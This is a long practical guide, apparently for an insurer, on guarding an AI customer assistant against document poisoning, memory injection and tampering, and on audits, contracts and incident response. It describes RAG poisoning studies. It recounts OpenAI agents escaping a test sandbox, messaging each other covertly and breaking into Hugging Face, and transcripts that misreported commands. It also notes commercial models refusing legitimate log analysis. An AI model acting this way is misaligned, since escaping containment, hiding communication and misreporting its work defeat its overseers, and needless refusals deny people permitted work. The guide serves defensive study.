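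The engineers who run the assistant shouldn't set the alarm thresholds alone, because they have to respond to the alarms and may have made the edits that trigger them. At the insurer, the head of claims decides which wrong answers would do the most harm, and the security manager sets the thresholds accordingly. Both must approve any later change to the thresholds. The engineer on call can switch the assistant off without permission, but it takes two people to switch it back on. Once a quarter, someone makes unannounced changes to a test copy and counts how many the checks catch, which gives partners a figure to judge the monitoring by.

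### Documents that change every day

The insurer can control which documents the assistant may use, even though nobody can freeze the whole document store. Price lists and policy wordings have clear owners, so the legal team can keep a manifest of approved versions.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this defence with 360 planted documents. Without it, poison recall, which measures how much planted material the system retrieved, was 0.969. When the software discarded everything missing from the manifest of approved documents, recall fell to zero. The initial search still found about 55 planted passages for each targeted question, but none reached the model. The defence blocks only unapproved material, so it wouldn't stop an insider who could add a false document to the manifest.

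The study also tested a second layer, which withheld an answer if it couldn't confirm the answer's sentences from the cited evidence. With all the defences on, the attack's strict success rate in one test fell from 15.7% to zero. But this layer withheld answers on 76% of all queries, and on 73% of the clean records. An insurance assistant that refused three in four questions would be of little use to customers, even though it would be safe from many attacks.

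Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, argue that the usual measure, attack success rate, hides the failures that defences cause. They compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. The defences prevented some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in other cases. Dahal and Xiong also distinguish mentioning a false answer from endorsing it. *GuardRAG* (2026), which describes a filter for retrieved documents, counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply, so an assistant that quoted a false price in order to correct it would fail. *GuardRAG* also measures how many harmless documents the filter removes, and the insurer should ask any seller of such a filter for that figure.

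Suppliers' guides change too often for the legal team to approve every line. The software can record who sent each new version and show a member of staff any change to a price, a phone number or a recommended firm. It can also stop the assistant from using these guides for figures that appear in the policy documents.

An automatic scan could score new guides for odd wording. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) set the threshold for one such score at the highest value among 1,000 randomly chosen clean texts. If new guides resemble the old ones, that rule should wrongly flag about one clean guide in a thousand. The paper's main subject is RAGOrigin, a method that traces a bad answer to the documents responsible and was tested on nine kinds of poisoning attack. The insurer's log already lists the documents behind each answer, so staff investigating a wrong figure may need to read only a few documents.

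### Notes on returning customers

The assistant writes its own notes on customers, so there is no approved copy to compare them with. Microsoft found that companies have planted instructions in this kind of memory.

The insurer can limit the damage by restricting what a note may contain. Its software accepts only a few fields, such as preferred language and open claim number, and rejects free text, which could carry an instruction. Every note links to the conversation that produced it and expires after 90 days. Customers can read and delete their own notes, and the assistant can never use one customer's notes to answer another customer.

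These rules won't catch a false claim number in a permitted field, so the assistant should look up anything important in the claims system instead of relying on memory. The insurer can also create fictional customers whose notes should never change and check those notes every hour. If the same new entry appears in hundreds of real customers' notes in one day, someone should investigate even if each note looks harmless.

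### Telling a fault from tampering

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's model, had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blames three bugs:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of them at first. A routine change to how servers shared the work on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
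- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- **A compiler error.** A change to how Claude chose words exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips. The likeliest word sometimes vanished from consideration. The bug came and went depending on unrelated factors, including whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

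Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. At the initial rate of 0.8%, only one or two of the insurer's 200 hourly questions would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to notice. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the live service.

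A similar case followed in spring 2026 in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, a change it explained in the product and reversed on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Users who suspected a deliberate change would have been partly right, since Anthropic had chosen the lower reasoning setting.

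The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, so approval by two people does not guarantee that a change is harmless. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set. Such a small decline is hard to detect. If it meant a fall from 80% to 77% correct, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would need roughly 2,400 answers to detect it 90% of the time. Anthropic now says it will run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's prompt and release riskier changes gradually.

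Both explanations are the company's own, and outsiders can't inspect its servers, but customers' records can provide some independent evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes how a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's account, although the account did not confirm all her claims.

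To tell a fault from tampering, the insurer should first compare the live system with the approved versions. If they match and the trouble began after an approved change, a fault is more likely. Any difference that nobody approved is an unauthorised change, even if the person who made it meant well. In a since-deleted post shown by Willison, xAI's Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed a prompt because they thought it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation.

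An engineer can then undo the suspected change on a test copy, see whether the problem disappears, and put the change back to see whether it returns. This identifies the cause, but to work out the motive the insurer also needs the access logs, the author's stated reason for the change, and some idea of who benefited. A sudden preference for one garage benefits that garage, whereas nobody gains from random Thai characters. An accidental fault can still look deliberate. Anthropic's routing tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same faulty server, so some people had a much worse experience than others, which could easily have looked like targeting. An insider can also hide a malicious edit inside an approved change, so a complete set of approvals doesn't rule out tampering.

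This work can take days, and customers will want to know sooner that something is wrong. Eight minutes after it appeared, OpenAI's status notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) said only that the company was investigating a potential issue and would share more later. The insurer can post something similar within minutes, but it shouldn't call the problem a technical fault until someone has checked the live system against the approved versions and read the access logs.

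## Using independent audits, certificates and contracts

The insurer's own staff chose the tests behind its claims about the assistant, ran them and wrote up the results. They may have done this honestly, but a failed check could lose the company a contract, and a broker reading the claims can't know whether staff left out a bad result. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem in what leading AI developers publish, which rarely lets readers tell exactly how a developer ran a test or whether it softened or withheld the findings.

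An outside auditor can read the raw logs, interview the engineer who was on call, and recognise when a test result means less than it seems to. If the auditor is also independent, it has little to lose by reporting bad news. But it may not have better tests than the insurer. If the insurer's scanner misses backdoors triggered by a topic, an auditor who runs the same scanner will miss them too. The auditor can still confirm that the insurer ran the scan on the right files and reported all the results.

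### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary so much in depth that "independently audited" means little on its own. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers can rely on an audit of a leading developer.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still assumes | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, through its normal interface and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Already in use |
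| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems and some company practices; samples of training logs and data; staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, including all models' weights and internal messages about safety | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
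| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus the computing hardware, with inspections at short notice | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

Suppose an executive at the insurer's outside provider secretly has the model trained to favour one car maker. An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss this, because it relies on the provider's written account of the training. An AAL-2 auditor might find it by luck in a sample of logs, but this level is designed to catch carelessness rather than fraud. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment and any large hidden training run. But teaching a model to favour one company could take very little computation, and only AAL-4 is meant to catch relatively small hidden runs.

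Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 is at least very difficult today and that AAL-4 is infeasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. AAL-3 depends on techniques such as proof of training and on compute accounting, which means tracking all of a company's computing power to show that none went to an undisclosed project. They describe this accounting as technically challenging. It is also hard to let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on protected hardware, but only with small systems that weren't in public use. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, a body to oversee them, and funding from someone other than the audited company. The dates in the table assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

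The proposal comes from people with a stake in auditing. Brundage co-founded a nonprofit, described in his *The Launch of AVERI*, to make audits of this kind universal, and some of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers. Their stake is a reason for some caution about how many audits they think the world needs, though the levels are no less useful for describing an audit.

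### Auditing the right thing, and for how long

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still leave readers with a false impression. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. They describe four ways this happens, and all of them could affect the insurer:

- The auditor examines the assistant on the public website, but brokers connect to a different version with fewer restrictions.
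- The weights stay the same after the audit, but someone changes the prompt or gives the model a new tool.
- Each part passes its own test, but the parts don't work safely together.
- The public service is well protected, but an intruder can reach the store of weights behind it.

So the auditor should first confirm that it is testing the system customers use. The insurer can help by giving the auditor the hashes of the live files rather than those of a demonstration copy.

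Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the system changes, so someone has to watch for changes. They suggest that auditors review matters that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor settings continuously. Similarly, a company with an aviation approval must seek an amendment if it no longer meets the requirements.

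It is hard to decide which changes are important. Accountants have working rules for how large an error must be before it matters, but Brundage and colleagues say that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. If every edit to the insurer's prompt cancelled the audit, the audit would last about a week, but if no edit did, someone could rewrite the prompt the day after the audit and keep the certificate. The insurer and its auditor could agree in advance that new weights, a new outside provider or a new tool will suspend the relevant finding. Ordinary prompt edits would not suspend it as long as the two required reviewers had approved them, but an edit without those approvals would suspend it immediately.

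### What the common certificates examine

The certificates that most companies advertise are much more general than an AI audit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. An outside certification body checks whether a company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses the effects of its AI systems and keeps improving its procedures. The standard includes controls for recording where data came from and for dealing with suppliers, but a company can leave out controls if it can justify doing so.

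SOC 2 is an American report format in which an accountant examines a company's controls over its services. The report always covers security, and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. This makes Type 2 much more useful to a broker. Either type can exclude a supplier's controls, so a clean report on the insurer may not cover the hosted model at all.

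Standards written for AI security address poisoning and tampering more directly. In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline requirements based on a British government code of practice. Developers who follow them must publish hashes of the model components they release, run security tests before release, and consider data poisoning when they list possible threats. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, instead sets rules for evaluators, such as disclosing conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard", although AVERI staff helped to write it.

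| Document | What it mainly covers | How it bears on tampering | Particular test for poisoning or backdoors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Records of data sources; control of suppliers | No |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether controls worked over a period | Access rights, approval of changes, logging | No |
| ETSI's baseline | Security of AI models and systems | Poisoning as a listed threat; hashes; security testing | No; the developer chooses the tests |
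| AEF-1 | The conduct of evaluators | Makes conflicts of interest visible | No |

A company with a poisoned model could therefore hold all the usual certificates without lying to anyone. The certificates are still useful evidence about the people and procedures around the model. A SOC 2 report might show that only four employees could change the live prompt, and that the accountant found two changes made without approval. The broker should ask for the full report rather than the logo, and check which systems it covers, which suppliers it excludes and what exceptions the accountant noted.

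### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

A seal can be a sign that a site is less trustworthy. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared privacy seals from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. TRUSTe-certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, at 5.4% against 2.5%. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which screened applicants more strictly, were slightly safer than average.

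SiteAdvisor's tests didn't measure the privacy practices that TRUSTe certified, so the study doesn't show that the certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules. But visitors who took the seal to mean a site was generally safe were wrong more often than if they had ignored it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A company with a good reputation gains little from a seal, while a doubtful company gains a lot, so doubtful companies are keener to apply. Suppose 1,000 companies run AI assistants and 100 of them have poor security. If 30% of those 100 apply for a seal and 10% of the other 900 do, the issuer gets 30 applicants with poor security and 90 with good security. If the issuer approves everyone, a quarter of certified companies have poor security, compared with about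 8% of those without a seal. If the issuer rejects 80% of the applicants with poor security and none of the others, the share of certified companies with poor security falls to about 6%.

In this example, a seal is better than no seal only if the issuer rejects more than two thirds of the poor applicants. An issuer that depends on application fees may not want to reject that many. Before displaying an AI security seal, the insurer should ask how many applicants failed last year and why. If nobody failed, the seal probably shows mainly that the holder paid the fee.

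Experiments on AI labels mostly measure how people react to a label, not whether the labelled system deserves it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Dishonest companies could benefit from this effect as much as honest ones. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested a label telling readers that AI had written a message about public policy. Most readers believed the label, but the message persuaded them about as much as it would have without it. Neither experiment tested a label claiming that a system was free from tampering, so neither supports putting a "tamper-free" badge on the insurer's website.

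### Who pays, and who is left to do the work

The oldest objection to auditing is that the audited company pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want contracts in which payment doesn't depend on the result, but admit that this isn't enough, because an auditor may soften a report in the hope of being rehired. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence to be threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. That limit is hard to meet in AI because there are only a few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues call for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment methods that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit.

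Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The same post announces that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the developer and shouldn't depend on it financially. An evaluator that is building a new line of business with a developer may technically meet that test and still find it awkward to criticise its partner.

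Audits may also become a box-ticking exercise, in which a company agrees to a narrow list of questions, passes, and leaves the riskier parts unexamined. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own methods, keep their test questions secret from the developer and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that each assessment be built around a developer's safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove. This works well for the insurer, which has already written claims that a test could disprove. But a company may make no claim about the part that worries people, so the auditor should also list what the company declined to claim.

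There are also too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from other firms, which would help with security but wouldn't produce many more experts on model training. This is less of a problem for the insurer because most of the claims it needs audited are about files, approvals and logs, which an ordinary security firm can check. That firm can bring in a specialist to review the backdoor tests.

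Suppose the insurer changed its prompt 45 times last year. Software can confirm that all 45 changes had the required approvals, but the auditor has to interview the reviewers to find out whether they read what they approved. If three changes went through unread and the auditor asks about 15 chosen at random, there is about a 71% chance that at least one of the three is in the sample. Asking about all 45 would take perhaps two more days, which the insurer may find worth paying for.

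After a clean audit, the insurer could write:

"In October 2026 an outside security firm repeated our file comparisons for 20 dates it chose. It also examined 15 of the year's 45 changes to the system prompt. It found no mismatches or missing approvals. It did not test the model for hidden behaviour or examine our outside provider. We paid for this work, and the firm's full report is available to partners."

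### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The insurer can't commission an audit of its hosted provider, so it depends on the access the provider gives others. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Events since then have shown how much the details of these arrangements matter.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. During that period, a misaligned model (one with aims its developer didn't intend) could try to poison its successor. Whether it succeeds may depend partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge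 by questioning the model.

The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

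Ten days later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these. Other evaluators start with less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

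An earlier review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. He also said that the review began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

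Readers of a report like this have to trust METR's judgement, although METR tells them where the gaps are. METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. By contrast, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published account of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of that account.

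OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests.

Critics say this falls short of the promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards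 exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The restriction on conversations matters because employees are often the most likely to know about an unauthorised change. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less, whatever the reason for the firings.

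Apollo accepted terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but concludes that the terms don't give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. That conclusion seems fair, at least for this first phase.

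The size of the audit team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more enthusiastic and hopes other developers will copy the arrangement. Both could be right, because six people with good access can find real problems but can't rule out others.

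For the insurer, what these assessments cover is a bigger limitation than their size. Most examine how models behave, whether they might work against their developers, and whether the developers would notice. Those questions overlap with tampering, but an evaluator could answer them all without checking who had access to the weights or where the fine-tuning data came from. The insurer therefore shouldn't tell brokers that METR or Apollo has "verified" its hosted model, but it can ask the provider to have its assessors check weight access and the source of the fine-tuning data next time.

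### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to guard against poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The article doesn't specify a test or how many planted backdoors a company must catch.

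The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. In most of the listed uses the company assesses its own compliance, so even when Article 15 applies, a partner may be relying on the company's word.

Article 15 may not apply to the insurer's assistant. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but an assistant that explains home cover and opens claims probably falls outside it. If the insurer later lets the model help set life insurance premiums for customers in the EU, the duty would probably apply.

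California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. The largest must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders, and how they use third parties to assess serious risks. The law doesn't require them to commission an audit, but the insurer can still read its provider's framework and cite it in discussions with the provider. The insurer should also ask whether Illinois's audit law or any other state law covers the provider, and request copies of any reports those laws require.

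States can also sue after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that the July attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may take years to decide these allegations, so the suit won't help a broker choosing a supplier this month.

In the White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies pledged to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but they have no federal obligation to do so. CNBC describes the accord as voluntary and notes that the companies are largely writing the rules themselves. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. Customers can therefore ask a signatory to name its auditor, but they can't require it to hire one.

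### Terms a partner can ask for

The law gives the broker little protection, so most has to come from its contract with the insurer. A contract can require the insurer to produce evidence, give warning and pay for losses, though it doesn't prevent tampering. The figures below are a starting point for negotiation.

| Term | What the broker could ask for | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Ten working days' notice of new weights or a new outside provider; a weekly list of prompt changes | Wording such as "material changes", with no definition |
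| Evidence on request | Logs and test results for any date the broker picks, within five working days; records kept for 18 months | A summary in place of the records |
| Audit rights | One audit a year, and another after the insurer withdraws a claim about the assistant | A right to audit only with the insurer's consent |
| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of a failed check that nobody can explain | A deadline that starts only when the insurer "confirms" an attack |
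| Liability | Payment for the broker's losses if the live system didn't match the approved version | A limit far below the likely loss |

The notice the insurer gives the broker has to suit the kind of change made to the assistant. The broker can't usefully review every correction to a price list, and if it receives 200 alerts a month it will stop reading them. But it needs time to test its quoting software against a new model. In an emergency, the insurer should be free to restore an earlier version at once and tell the broker the same day.

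The broker, or an auditor it appoints, should choose which records to examine, since the insurer could otherwise prepare good records for a few days. The contract should also let the auditor report anything the insurer refused to show. METR and Apollo obtained a similar right from much larger companies, and it places almost no burden on an honest insurer. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason. The insurer can fairly insist on keeping its customers' data and its methods for catching intruders confidential. The broker could pay for routine audits, and the insurer for any that find a breach.

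Data protection law may not guarantee the broker a prompt warning. Under British and EU rules, a company generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. If someone changes the excess in a price list, there may be no personal data involved and so no duty to tell anyone. The contract should therefore count the notice period from the failed check. The first notice can be two sentences giving the time of the failure and the parts of the system it affected.

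Liability is usually the hardest term to agree on. If the insurer pays only when the broker can prove an attack, the broker will rarely recover anything, because the insurer holds the logs and an attack can look like an ordinary fault. It's better to require payment whenever the live system differs from the approved version, which either side can check. This wouldn't cover a model that was already poisoned when the insurer approved it, so the contract should also require the insurer to honor answers it has confirmed in writing.

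Suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees paid over the previous year. If a tampered price list leads the broker to send 400 clients a wrong figure, and each error costs £500 to put right, the loss is £200,000. If the broker pays £60,000 a year in fees, that limit would leave it £140,000 short. The broker can ask for a higher limit for tampering, or for proof that the insurer is insured for it, though many policies were written without poisoned models in mind.

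The insurer needs matching terms from its own suppliers before it promises any of this. A large model provider may refuse to change its standard terms for one customer. If the provider allows itself 72 hours to report an incident, the insurer can promise to warn brokers within 24 hours of hearing about it, but not within 24 hours of the incident. The insurer should show brokers which terms it failed to get. Brokers that find the gap too large can ask the insurer never to send their clients' questions to the hosted model, or ask for the right to disconnect without penalty after a failed check.

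## Responding when a compromise is suspected

At 2 a.m. on Tuesday 9 February, the insurer's nightly comparison shows that a home-insurance price list in the document store doesn't match the legal team's copy. The assistant may have quoted wrong figures at any time since the last clean comparison, 24 hours earlier. The engineer on call switches the assistant off within ten minutes. She doesn't know whether a botched update or an intruder caused the mismatch, and a hasty repair could make it impossible to find out.

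### The order of work

1. **Preserve the evidence.** She copies the logs, the altered file and the state of the affected machines to an account that an intruder on those machines couldn't reach.
2. **Isolate the affected parts.** She disconnects them from the network and revokes the passwords and keys stored on them. If someone is still doing damage, she does this first.
3. **Establish what the intruder could read and what they could change.** The permissions on each stolen password or key give the outer limit, and the logs show how much of it the intruder used.
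4. **Compare every released item with a trusted record.** This includes the items that nobody suspects.
5. **Restore from a version known to be good.** That version has to predate the intrusion, so last night's backup may not qualify.
6. **Notify the people affected.** The full account comes last, but the first warning should go out within the hour.

OpenAI had trouble responding to a compromise in July 2026. AI agents that it was testing had been leaving each other messages in an internal package store, which supplies software to other machines, and on 4 July their activity crashed the store. Exame's *'Deveríamos ter agido antes', diz OpenAI sobre invasão* (2026) reports that the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, accidentally erasing the messages before anyone had understood what they implied. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and within days they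 had broken into Hugging Face.

An intruder may also falsify the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation of the same agents, found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misreported some of the commands the agents had run, though always on a small scale. The insurer should give most weight to logs that the suspect could not write to.

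The first list of stolen credentials is likely to be incomplete, so revoking every credential the intruder could have reached is safer than waiting for proof of theft. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the intruder disguised its traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding it, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze.

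Hugging Face also had trouble getting AI models to help analyse the logs. Commercial models refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The insurer already runs an open-weight model, but it needs a second one, tested in advance, to investigate incidents in which the first may be compromised.

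### What Hugging Face could show

From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems after escaping the environment meant to contain them during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site), and had verified that its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean.

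Hugging Face followed with a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Investigators had recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, partly from logs the agents left on a machine outside the company. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. noze adds that the intruder gained permission to change source code. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes, and the published images and packages matched their expected hashes.

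Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against overinterpreting these findings, since the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't mean that nobody had write access. An intruder can have read access only, have write access but not use it, or change something that never reaches users.

| Question | What Hugging Face reported | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
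| What did the intruder read? | Internal data, credentials and five customer datasets | Recovered logs of the intruder's actions, matched with the company's own logs | Actions that neither set of logs recorded |
| What could the intruder change? | Source code, and the machines it controlled | Permissions attached to stolen credentials | Whether investigators found every stolen credential |
| What did the intruder change? | No unauthorised changes to source code found | Review of the code's history | Changes that looked legitimate |
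| What reached users? | Published packages and images matched their digests | Comparison of hashes | Whether the expected digests were themselves sound; items with no trusted digest |

The digest comparison is the strongest evidence here, provided that Hugging Face recorded the expected digests before 9 July and kept them where the intruder couldn't edit them.

The code review depends more on judgement. noze reports that the intruder opened a pull request (a proposal to change code) to test the automated build system. A careful customer would ask what happened to that proposal and whether the reviewers counted it. Forlini reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the technical report, said the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. This is some further evidence that the agents held back from damage, but it does not show that the source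 code is unchanged, because a person or program can add a line to a source file without making such a request.

Public models are harder to verify. Users upload them, so Hugging Face may have no independent record of what each one should contain, and the July statement doesn't explain how the company looked for tampering. "No evidence" is therefore a weaker claim than the one about packages. The insurer downloaded its base model and recorded the files' hash on 3 March, four months before the intrusion, so nothing the agents did in July could have altered that copy.

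Hugging Face revised the technical report after publishing it. According to Forlini, the company quietly added on 29 July that Modal, a cloud provider, had not been compromised, and that the agents had used an unsecured service run by one of Modal's customers. The description of the five datasets also seems to have become more cautious. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes what is probably the earlier text, which said the datasets contained the test's solutions. In the version Schneier quoted on 3 August, their names and files only suggested a connection. The changes made the report more accurate, but readers of the first version would probably never have learned of them. A dated note at the top would have solved this.

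### What OpenAI and outside investigators added

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. According to Willison, OpenAI learned of that role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because somebody had used them in the attack.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, included several facts missing from Hugging Face's first statement. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The stolen credentials covered cloud services, private networks, code repositories and staff messaging, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent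 AI hack*. The Japanese news site Mynavi News reports in *OpenAIのAIはなぜHugging Faceを侵害したのか、詳細な調査結果を公表* (2026) that some agents also copied part of Hugging Face's non-public test data into a public dataset. Nobody found that the agents had altered a published package.

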